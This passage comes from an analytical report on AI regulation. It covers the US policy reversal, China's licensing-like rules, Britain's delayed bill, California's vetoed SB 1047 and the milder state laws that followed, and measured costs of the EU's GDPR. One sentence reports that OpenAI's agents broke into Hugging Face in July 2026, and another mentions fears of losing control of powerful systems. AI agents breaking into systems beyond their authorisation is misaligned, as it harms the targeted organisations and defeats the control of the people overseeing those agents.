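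His argument about security is stronger, because AI can endanger the country that builds it. He expects future models to help small groups make biological weapons, and he warns that companies racing towards more powerful systems may lose control of them. The main difficulty is that American rules on model developers cannot stop someone from downloading a dangerous Chinese model. That is a good argument for agreements with China and for safeguards that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as Abiri's example of screening orders for synthetic DNA. It is a weaker argument for leaving American developers unregulated, since their models could do the same damage. Gan's model of racing laboratories supports the argument about China up to a point, since one laboratory slowing down alone achieved much less than a common rule.

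The China argument also wrongly assumes that Chinese companies are free of comparable rules. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. Officials test the model before they accept the registration, so in practice registration works much like a licence. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies are to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. By March 2025 regulators had registered 346 services. China also has binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and since September 2025 it has required labels on AI-generated content.

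These rules have caused delays. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie in March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. The Chinese government has considered such drawbacks too. The first draft of the rules would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final version requires only that they take effective measures to improve its accuracy.

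Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American frontier under a system close to the prior approval that Altman called disastrous. This counts against the idea that any early rule would make a country lose the AI race. It does not prove that strict safety rules would be a light burden, because the Chinese system exists mainly to control political content. It also exempts research and models that companies do not offer to the Chinese public, so it delays product releases more than the development of new models. Chinese laboratories can also catch up partly by learning from the outputs of American models, while the leading laboratories have no one ahead of them to learn from.

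How much an American rule would help China depends on what the rule requires. Biden's reporting duty would have taken each company about 330 hours a year, too little to affect a seven-month lead over China. A licence could take much longer. According to Altman's 2023 testimony, OpenAI spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. A mandatory wait that long for every model would have used up most of the lead in products on sale, though companies could have kept developing their next models while they waited.

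Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said at the 2025 hearing that the AI race would be won by the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts, since 78% of people live outside both China and the United States. His written statement added that other countries will use American AI only if they can trust it. If he is right, rules that foreign buyers value could help American companies abroad.

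### Britain's delayed bill

Britain responded to the same pressures differently. It hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and persuaded both the United States and China to sign the summit's declaration. It also turned a £100 million task force into an AI Safety Institute. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that the new government had not kept that promise a year later. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. That month Britain also declined to sign the Paris declaration, complaining that the text was vague on global governance and weak on national security.

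The British government continued to fund research into the danger, however. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and free speech from its work, but kept its research on serious threats and gave it about £66 million a year. Ministers who had persuaded themselves that the risk was not real would have had little reason to spend that money. Britain is a fairly clear case of a government postponing a remedy because of its cost and diplomatic consequences while still treating the problem as real. The institute can find dangerous behaviour in a model, but it cannot make a company fix the problem without a law.

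### Explanations for the American reversal

The climate debate suggested three tests for the charge of self-deception: whether people who object to the cost also play down the danger, whether they start to doubt the danger after a forecast of high costs but no new evidence, and whether visible damage makes them concerned again.

On the first test, the American record mostly shows objections to the remedy, with Vance's speech the main exception. The executive orders contained little about catastrophic risk. That omission is ambiguous, but the administration kept a centre to test for such risk, which it probably would not have done if it thought the danger imaginary. Some of the hostility to "AI safety" was also unrelated to catastrophe. Kraus notes that many Republicans saw the phrase as cover for left-wing policies on race, gender and misinformation.

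The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order ten months before CCIA published its first estimate, so the figures came too late to have caused the government's reversal. The change of president explains it better, because the new administration did what its party had promised. But that cannot explain similar changes elsewhere. France turned against binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before Trump's election. At the time, a former French minister who had co-founded the AI company Mistral warned that the costs could kill the company.

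Lobbying also explains some of US policy. Technology leaders backed the moratorium, which the Senate rejected, but they got an executive order with a similar aim five months later. Lobbying works best on politicians who already tend to agree, though, and the Trump administration had opposed AI rules before the campaign for the moratorium began.

Individuals who changed position are better evidence than governments that did, because a government's position can change when a new administration takes office. Jared Polis, the governor of Colorado, signed one of the country's broadest AI laws in 2024 and supported the federal moratorium a year later. He had published his reservations about the law on the day he signed it, so this was less of a reversal than it appears.

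Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, also describes the 2025 hearing as a notable shift in stance for Altman and other industry leaders. Altman attributed his greater fear of regulation to experience, and he may have been right to change his view. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every week, so he had reason to think that delay would do more harm than it had seemed likely to in 2023.

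In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. If evidence like this had driven his change of mind, he should have become more supportive of licensing. The main guess in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* is that he was representing his business and fitting in with the political mood, which would not require self-deception.

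The third test requires a serious incident that the public can see. The federal government had not faced one on that scale until OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so its record before then cannot show whether visible harm would have revived its earlier concern.

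## California's SB 1047 and the narrower state laws that followed

In August 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted milder laws on the same subject, and OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has supported several of them. Comparing the bill with these laws helps identify which duties its opponents would not accept.

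### What SB 1047 required

The bill's author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further to adapt it, took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

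A threshold based on computing power suits early regulation because a developer can calculate how much computing a model will use before training begins, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. A leading chip in 2024 performed roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second and rented for about $2 an hour. At those rates, training with 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million, so a model that reached the bill's computing threshold would also have passed its $100 million cost threshold. If the price of computing then halved, the same training would cost $69 million and the bill would no longer cover it.

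SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, ensure they could shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. Before release, they would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have prohibited release if the model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have required developers to get an independent audit every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Operators of very large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were.

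Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and up to 30% for later violations. These fines would have applied only if the violation had harmed people or property or created an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer merely skipped an audit, the attorney general could have asked a court to order one. The bill combined duties that applied before harm with penalties that mostly came after it, as in Shavell's model of regulation and liability together. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care,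 a court could have compared its precautions with those of developers of similar models, which would have made the standard less demanding if the whole industry was careless.

### The objections to the bill

The start-up investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would burden new companies. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote that it would harm American innovation despite its good intentions. Her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). World Labs would have had to spend more than 40% of that on training a single model before the bill applied to it. The direct burden on start-ups would therefore have been very small. The indirect burden could have been larger, because many start-ups build on models that bigger companies release for free.

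Meta, which released models that anyone could download, warned that SB 1047 would discourage developers from doing so. Critics also feared that developers would have to be able to shut down copies that other people had downloaded. The final text required this ability only for models the developer still controlled. But developers would also have had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause critical harm, and the bill counted removing safeguards as a modification. A developer who publishes a model cannot stop others from removing its safeguards. The objection was therefore partly right, because the bill would have made publishing the most expensive models legally riskier. Supporters could answer that publishing these models is also more dangerous, and that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee.

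OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. After the veto, Jennifer Barrera, head of the California Chamber of Commerce, said it would have put the state's place as the global hub of AI innovation "at tremendous risk" (CalChamber, 2024). Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. The bill's definition of a developer did not depend on location, so a company that moved to Texas but still sold to Californians would not have escaped it. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, also mentions CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill proposed for researchers and start-ups and that the legislature would still have had to fund.

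Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, objected that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrated ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill because they took the hypothetical dangers seriously. Mowshowitz, a blogger who also supported it, replied that the required safeguards mostly meant having, publishing and following a safety policy. That fairly describes the protocol, and a developer whose tests found no danger would have had little more to do. But the bill's audits, shutdown capability and ban on risky releases went further.

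Not everyone in the industry opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and after amendments in August 2024 it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned a company the bill would have covered, supported it.

### What Newsom objected to

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill left out smaller, specialised models, which might prove as dangerous as large ones, and so would give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

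A law that regulated AI by its use could answer both complaints. It would work well against a biased hiring tool. It would do less about the harms SB 1047 covered, since a person who plans an attack on a power grid with an ordinary chatbot is not using a product built for a high-risk setting. It would also put more of the burden on the companies that adapt models, and Laufer and colleagues showed that weak rules for those companies could make products less safe.

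Newsom vetoed the bill but supported acting before harm. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", and he called for "proactive guardrails". He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and he thought a California-only approach might well be justified. He did not play down the danger, so the message contains no sign of self-deception.

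Newsom wanted rules based on more evidence, specifically an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, but he did not explain how much analysis would be enough. A governor could use such an open-ended condition to postpone a law forever, though Newsom signed an AI law the following year.

Newsom wrote only briefly about cost in the message. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and mentioned a danger of curtailing innovation, but gave no figure for the cost. Twelve days earlier, at a Salesforce conference, he had spoken more directly about the bill's "chilling effect" on open-source developers.

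SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, casts doubt on his stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and it ignores small models and the setting in which a model is used. If size had been his decisive objection, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. The main changes were lighter duties and smaller penalties, which suggests that the burden on companies mattered more to him than the veto message implied. He may also have become more worried as models improved, but that would not explain why he accepted a threshold he had criticised.

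### The laws that passed

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as versions of one template. All three define a frontier model by the same computing threshold and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 instead regulate the people who audit AI.

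| Law | Applies to | Main duties | Maximum fine | Start date | Industry position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | None | OpenAI, Meta and CalChamber opposed; Anthropic cautiously favourable |
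| SB 53, California (2025) | Models above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Anthropic in favour; trade groups opposed |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025, amended 2026) | Same as SB 53 | Framework, incident reports, ownership statement | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour |
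| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection, yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour; TechNet critical |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California (2026) | AI auditors | Registration, independence rules, voluntary higher credential | Loss of registration and referral to the attorney general | SB 813 January 2027; compulsory registration January 2029 | OpenAI in favour; Business Software Alliance opposed |

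The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was probably the most expensive of the dropped duties, because it could have delayed or stopped a product. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of the ban and a 90% cut in the fines. Neither SB 53 nor SB 315 contains the ban, and the requirements for a shutdown capability and customer checks were also dropped.

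Penalties fell even further in California. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing power for training could have faced a first fine of $100 million, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. The new laws also raise the property damage threshold for a catastrophe from $500 million to more than $1 billion, though death or serious injury to more than 50 people also counts.

The duties that survived are process rules in Casper and colleagues' sense. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom wrote that the law would help the state "monitor, evaluate, and respond to" safety incidents. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, as SB 1047 would have. According to the Governor of California (2025), the state's technology department must recommend updates to SB 53 every year, which should make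 the law easier to correct.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records that earlier versions of California's SB 53, a law on companion chatbots and a bill on bias in health care all required yearly independent audits, but legislators removed the requirement from each. Illinois adopted the requirement in July 2026. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously and that only five state senators, all Republicans, voted against it. She also reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first qualifies, but Davis Wright Tremaine and Latham & Watkins (2026) find no audit duty in the New York law.

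The Illinois audits check only whether a company has obeyed the law and its own safety framework. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a developer could do everything it had promised and still release something dangerous. SB 1047's auditors would also have assessed whether developers had met their duty to take reasonable care.

In a letter about AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other California trade groups objected to audits because the auditing industry was, they wrote, "virtually non-existent" and had no common standards or rules of professional conduct. California responded by regulating auditors. As enacted, AB 1405 requires anyone selling AI compliance audits from 2029 onward to register, and it bars auditors from having a financial interest in the companies they assess (CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 lets auditors apply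 for a higher credential.

According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), TechNet also opposed SB 813 because several states were writing different standards, and the Business Software Alliance made the same complaint about both bills. TechNet's two objections are consistent, since national standards would satisfy both. But until such standards exist, a state that accepted both objections would neither require audits nor prepare for them.

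The new California laws do not require developers to hire an auditor, but an audit may still help a company that is later sued, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. SB 1119, enacted the same month, does require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered officials to speed up implementation of the auditing laws and raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside AI companies and creating a government-verified "kill switch". Two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

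### What the state laws cost

The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives a cost estimate for one of these laws, which would create a register of AI auditors. California's Government Operations Agency expected the register to cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year under the version of the bill then before the Senate. Fiscal analyses like this one count only public money, so the estimate leaves out what auditors and developers would spend.

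Auditors would have paid fees towards the register. If ten of them registered and their fees covered the whole cost, each would pay $500,000 to $1 million a year. Fees that high could keep small auditors out of the market and worsen the shortage of auditors. The cost would matter much less to developers. Even $10 million is 2% of the revenue of a company just large enough to face the heaviest duties, and no single company would pay all of it.

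The Commerce Department's estimate for Biden's reporting rule works out to about $167,000 a year per company, which gives a rough idea of the cost of paperwork. The state laws demand more, including a safety framework and procedures for reporting incidents. If complying took thirty times as long, it would cost about $5 million a year, or 1% of revenue for the smallest company subject to all the duties and 0.05% for one with $10 billion in revenue. Audits would add to this, and the California Board of Accountancy warned that their cost could vary greatly between auditors because AB 1405 did not settle who could perform them or how.

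Companies can also reuse most of the work they do for one state in the others. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the state laws an emerging patchwork, and developers do have to deal with different agencies and deadlines. But a framework written for California should need few changes for New York or Illinois. For these laws, that overlap contradicts CCIA's assumption that each new state law will conflict with another state's. Audits are the main exception, because only Illinois requires them.

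SB 1047 could have cost far more through delay than through compliance. Suppose a model would earn $200 million a month, and a dispute over whether its risk was reasonable delayed its release by three months. The developer would lose up to $600 million in sales, and its customers would go without the model. SB 53 cannot cause a comparable delay, because a developer that publishes the required documents does not need the state's permission to release a model.

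### Effects since SB 53 took effect

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that companies would leave California, withhold models or lose investment. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and its duties are so much lighter that its record can show only whether a mild law has these effects, not whether SB 1047 would have had them.

Relocating would not exempt a developer from SB 53, because the law applies to developers that serve Californians from anywhere. A developer could avoid the law by withholding its models from the state, but that would be expensive. Illinois lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the American AI market. A developer with $500 million in American sales, distributed across states in the same way, would give up about $200 million a year by leaving all three to avoid duties that probably cost a few million.

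In 2026, Anthropic kept its prominent Mythos model off the public market, saying it was too powerful a cyberweapon to release. Because Anthropic's reason was the danger, the case is not evidence that SB 53 kept products from customers. A count of withheld models would be misleading unless it separated those withheld because of legal burdens from those withheld for safety.

One year of investment figures would reveal little about SB 53's effect. Investors have put large sums into AI worldwide, so investment in California could rise even if the law had discouraged some of it. The usual remedy, comparing California with states that have no such law, would not help because SB 53 also covers developers in those states.

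OpenAI's conduct suggests that it did not find SB 53 crippling. In April 2026, a few months after the law took effect, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that California, New York and Illinois could lead with "aligned frameworks", though OpenAI still preferred a federal law. OpenAI later supported the Illinois bill, a stricter version of SB 53 with yearly audits, and then both of California's auditing bills.

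The likelier explanation for OpenAI's support is that a few similar state laws are easier to comply with than many different ones. That would also explain why its position softened after 2024 without OpenAI changing its mind about SB 1047. It may also have wanted rules that hurt its smaller rivals, but this is a weak explanation because companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt.

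### Utah's HB 286

Utah's HB 286 would have imposed low costs, so it should have had an easier time if high costs were the main reason for opposing state AI laws. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked in sales at Google, wrote the bill. Its heaviest duties applied to developers that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and earned at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Large chatbots that children were likely to use would also have needed a child protection plan, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

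A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate.

Developers covered by HB 286 were already publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents under SB 53, so those parts of the bill would have added little to their costs. The child protection plan and the whistleblowers' right to sue would have added more, but Fiefia could have removed them if they were the problem. The White House ruled out that kind of compromise by calling the bill unfixable. It seems to have objected to state regulation of AI developers in general, which fits the executive order against state AI laws that Trump had signed two months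 earlier. The reason for that policy may be the cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws, but HB 286 copied the main features of an existing law and would have added little to the patchwork.

Utah's senators may have had reasons of their own for letting the bill die. Opposition from a Republican president would carry more weight in Utah, which Republicans control, than in California, New York or Illinois, which all have Democratic governors and legislatures. Yet in June Fiefia won a Republican primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote. Sponsoring the bill evidently didn't keep him from winning, but voters weigh many issues in a primary, so his victory doesn't prove that Republican voters wanted the bill.

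## The EU's data protection law: measured costs of an early rule

The state AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their costs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, has applied since May 25, 2018, and researchers have studied its costs more than those of any other broad rule for digital business. It is a form of early regulation that requires firms to have a legal basis for using personal data, keep the data secure, record what they do with it, and correct or delete it when people ask. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

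The law took effect on a single day across a market of about 500 million people, so researchers can look for a break in the data at a known date. It covers more than 20 million firms, which allows large samples. Firms that served only Americans did not have to comply, so researchers can use them as a comparison group. But *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a legal overview, describes the GDPR as an extension and refinement of a 1995 privacy directive. The studies therefore measure the cost of tightening privacy law, which may be less than the cost of introducing it for the first time.

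### Difference-in-differences

Most of the studies use difference-in-differences. Suppose European firms stored 100 terabytes of data before the law and 120 afterwards, while similar American firms went from 200 to 300. The American firms grew by 50%, so the European firms would probably have reached 150 without the law. The estimated effect is a 20% reduction from that level, even though the European firms stored more than before.

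The method assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the law. Researchers can check whether they grew at the same rate before the law, but not whether they would have continued to. The method also assumes that the law did not affect the comparison group. If American firms adopted European standards too, the method understates the effect. *Global Web, Local Privacy* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, reports that multinational companies often do this, and that even websites meant for people outside the EU reduced their connections to web technology companies.

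Comparing Europe with the United States overstates the law's effect on Europe if the law moves business from one to the other. Suppose each region would have had 100 investment deals without the law, and the law moves ten of them from Europe to the United States. Europe then has 90 deals and the United States 110, so Europe appears to have lost 18% of its deals when it lost 10%.

### Data storage and production costs

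The most precise estimates of what the law cost ordinary firms come from the records of a large cloud-computing provider. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, which they revised in February 2026, compared about 16,300 European firms with 16,400 American firms in the same industries and with similar earlier usage. The two groups had moved together before the law. In its second year, the European firms stored 26% less data than the comparison implied and did 15% less computing. (The 26% is a difference in logarithms. As an ordinary percentage it is about 23%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 26%.)

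Some of the data that firms stopped storing may have been worth little, so the fall in storage doesn't measure the law's cost. To estimate that cost, Demirer and colleagues calculated how much the price of data would have had to rise for firms to change their mix of data and computing as they did, and found an average of 22%. But data makes up only 23% of what firms spend on data and computing, and that combined spending is a small part of their total costs.

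| | Software | Services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the cost of data | 28.1% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
| Increase in the cost of data and computing together | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Data and computing as a share of total costs | 11.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Increase in total variable costs | 0.62% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Plausible range for that increase | 0.29–1.57% | 0.08–0.26% | 0.02–0.17% |

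Across the three sectors, the increase is about €18.1 billion a year. This estimate excludes multinational companies, fixed costs such as a data protection officer's salary, and any innovation that the law discouraged. In surveys that Demirer and colleagues cite, firms reported compliance costs from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large ones, though the figures vary greatly depending on who responded.

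The law can look expensive or cheap depending on whether one quotes the 26% or the 0.08%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review of data law with particular attention to India, treats how the cost was distributed as the more reliable finding. In the cloud data, the cost of data rose by 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and by 14% for the largest. The review recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies, as India's privacy law allows the government to do.

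During the study, the effect on storage doubled from 13% in the first year to 26% in the second, probably because firms took time to change their systems. In later data, it appears to have levelled off around the end of 2020, but by then the pandemic and a Californian privacy law had made the comparison less reliable.

### The apps that disappeared

The law could have raised production costs only slightly and still greatly reduced the number of new products. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, looked for this effect in data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the law took effect. The number of new apps fell by 47% afterwards, with a confidence interval of roughly 30% to 60%.

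Janßen and colleagues compared apps before and after the law took effect because they could not find a group of apps it had left untouched. In the year after it took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did 38% to 50% of apps from Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan. They conclude that the law affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide cause unrelated to the law could also explain these figures. For example, Google was cleaning up its store in this period and removed more than 700,000 apps in 2017 for breaking its policies.

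The timing suggests that the law caused the exits, since Google's largest purge came earlier. Apps that asked for sensitive information, such as a user's location or contacts, were also about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that did not (30% against 16%). The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to the law. It also occurred in Apple's store, which rules out a cause specific to Google, but it began before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the app market may have been maturing. New apps in Google's store averaged only about 60,000 a quarter in 2020, down from 200,000 before the decline, and other causes are more likely to have contributed to a decline that lasted this long.

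Developers' own accounts suggest a smaller effect. In a 2019 survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had left the business.

The third of apps that left around the time the law took effect accounted for only about 3% of usage, so few people would have missed them. The larger potential loss is the apps that developers never launched. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall, so the decline included would-be successes as well as failures. This suggests that developers could not reliably tell in advance which apps would succeed, or they would have dropped only the unpromising ones.

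From this, Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers will eventually get 32% less benefit from apps. They simulated removing 47% of the apps in the 2017 store at random. If developers can predict success to the limited extent that the installation figures imply, the loss is 17.5%. If instead apps are much closer substitutes than in the main estimate, it is about 13%. All three figures depend on the law having caused the entire fall in new apps. The study is still some of the best evidence that early rules deprive people of useful products, because the researchers counted products rather than just assuming they would have existed.

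Any assessment of the loss also has to consider the gain in privacy, which Demirer and colleagues explicitly leave out. Janßen and colleagues make a rough comparison. The average app asked for 1.42 sensitive permissions before the law and 1.32 afterwards. Earlier studies suggest that each permission costs a user between $0.25 and $2.50 a year, so for someone with 45 apps the improvement is worth between $1.13 and $11.25. The 32% loss is $28.74 per user, and the 17.5% loss would be about $16, not far above the top of the range for privacy.

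Janßen and colleagues place little weight on their dollar estimates of consumer benefit, so the comparison cannot show that the law did more harm than good. Permission counts also leave out other possible benefits, such as fewer data breaches and the right to have information deleted. But part of the improvement in permissions continued an earlier trend, so not all of it can be attributed to the law.

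### Venture investment

Start-ups depend on investors who can take their money elsewhere, so a fall in investment could be an early sign of lost competitiveness. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared deals in the EU with deals elsewhere. Their first estimate was 18% fewer deals, according to ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018). A later PR Newswire press release about Jia and Wagman's work gave 26% fewer deals a month and 34% less money per deal, which together would cut the money raised by about half.

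These are relative declines, so they would include some double counting if investors moved money from Europe to the United States. Wagman also acknowledged funding from Data Catalyst, whose head of research praised the work in the press release. That funding is a reason to look closely at the result, but the pattern of the effect gives it some support. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the version published in *Marketing Science*, reports a much smaller effect between the law's adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018. The effect was strongest for newer ventures, those that relied on data and those that sold to consumers, the kinds of company one would expect a privacy law to affect most.

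*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) addresses another weakness, the possibility that European investment was slowing for unrelated reasons. It adds a third comparison, between industries that depend heavily on data and those that do not. A general European slowdown should affect both, so the extra comparison removes its effect. In the data-dependent European industries, financing rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups. American investors also became less likely to lead a round or to finance a company alone.

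European investors may have replaced some of the Americans, so European start-ups did not necessarily lose 19% of their funding. The study's data end in 2019, so they cannot show whether American investors returned once the law became familiar.

### Market concentration and weak enforcement

Websites use outside companies, or vendors, for advertising, visitor statistics and other services, and many of these vendors collect personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the vendors on more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU, and were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, puts the resulting increase in the vendor market's concentration at 17%, mostly among vendors that use personal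 data.

Concentration rose within a week, before any regulator had fined anyone under the new law, so weak or overly cautious enforcement against the largest companies cannot have caused the initial rise. Websites may still have expected regulators to be lenient with Google and Facebook. Johnson and colleagues also found that websites facing larger potential penalties dropped more vendors, which suggests that websites took the threat of fines seriously.

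Large companies could have gained even under strict enforcement, because a website might reasonably expect a big vendor to have better lawyers and security. According to the legal overview, companies that deal directly with consumers also have an advantage over advertising firms that consumers have never heard of. Demirer and colleagues found that data storage fell somewhat more in countries with strict privacy regulators than in those with lenient ones, but the difference was within the margin of error. Their measure of strictness came from a 2008 survey of firms, so it is a poor guide to what regulators did ten years later.

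Weak enforcement may better explain why the effect on vendors faded. Overall vendor use and concentration had returned to roughly their earlier levels by the end of 2018, but the change lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. Websites may have gone back to their old vendors because they saw few fines. If so, the recovery does not show that firms had learned to comply cheaply, and a well-enforced rule could have a more lasting effect.

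The largest fines came years after the law took effect. Demirer and colleagues counted more than €3 billion in published fines, of which Meta and Amazon accounted for about €1.9 billion. But a quarter of the 1,730 fines were below €2,000, and restaurants were among the businesses fined. *Global Web, Local Privacy* concludes that the structure of the tracking industry remains largely unaffected. The law may therefore have imposed costs on small vendors without much changing the industry it was meant to restrain.

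### French firms with 49 employees

Exempting small firms is an obvious remedy if uniform duties weigh most on them, but it can discourage them from growing. In France, companies face much heavier labour regulation once they reach 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* to study how rules affect innovation, measured by patents. According to ITIF (2021), their data covered more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007.

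The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold. Growing demand for a firm's products normally encourages it to invent more, but this effect is weaker for firms just below the threshold. A company with 45 employees that develops a better product may need to hire ten people to make it, and the extra regulation would then reduce its gain from the invention. Using a model built from these data, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the regulation reduces innovation across the French economy by a little over 5%.

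The harm was confined to incremental patents, which improve existing technology, according to a brief by the same economists for the Cato Institute. Radical innovation was probably unaffected, because a firm that expects to grow far beyond 50 employees has little reason to stop at 49. The result is therefore less worrying for AI laws with a threshold of $500 million in revenue. A developer trying to build one of the world's best models is unlikely to hold its revenue at $490 million to avoid publishing a safety framework. Very few AI developers are close to that threshold anyway, while thousands of French firms have close to 50 employees. Much lower thresholds, or ones that trigger much heavier duties, could have effects more like those in France.

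### Applying the results to frontier AI developers

The GDPR is expensive in total largely because it applies to so many firms. If 15 frontier developers each spent $5 million a year to comply with a safety law, the total would be $75 million, less than half a percent of the annual cost that Demirer and colleagues estimate for the GDPR. The finding that small firms suffer most does not apply directly to the American state laws either, because they reserve their heaviest duties for large developers. The finding is more relevant to the EU's AI Act, which covers a wider range of companies.

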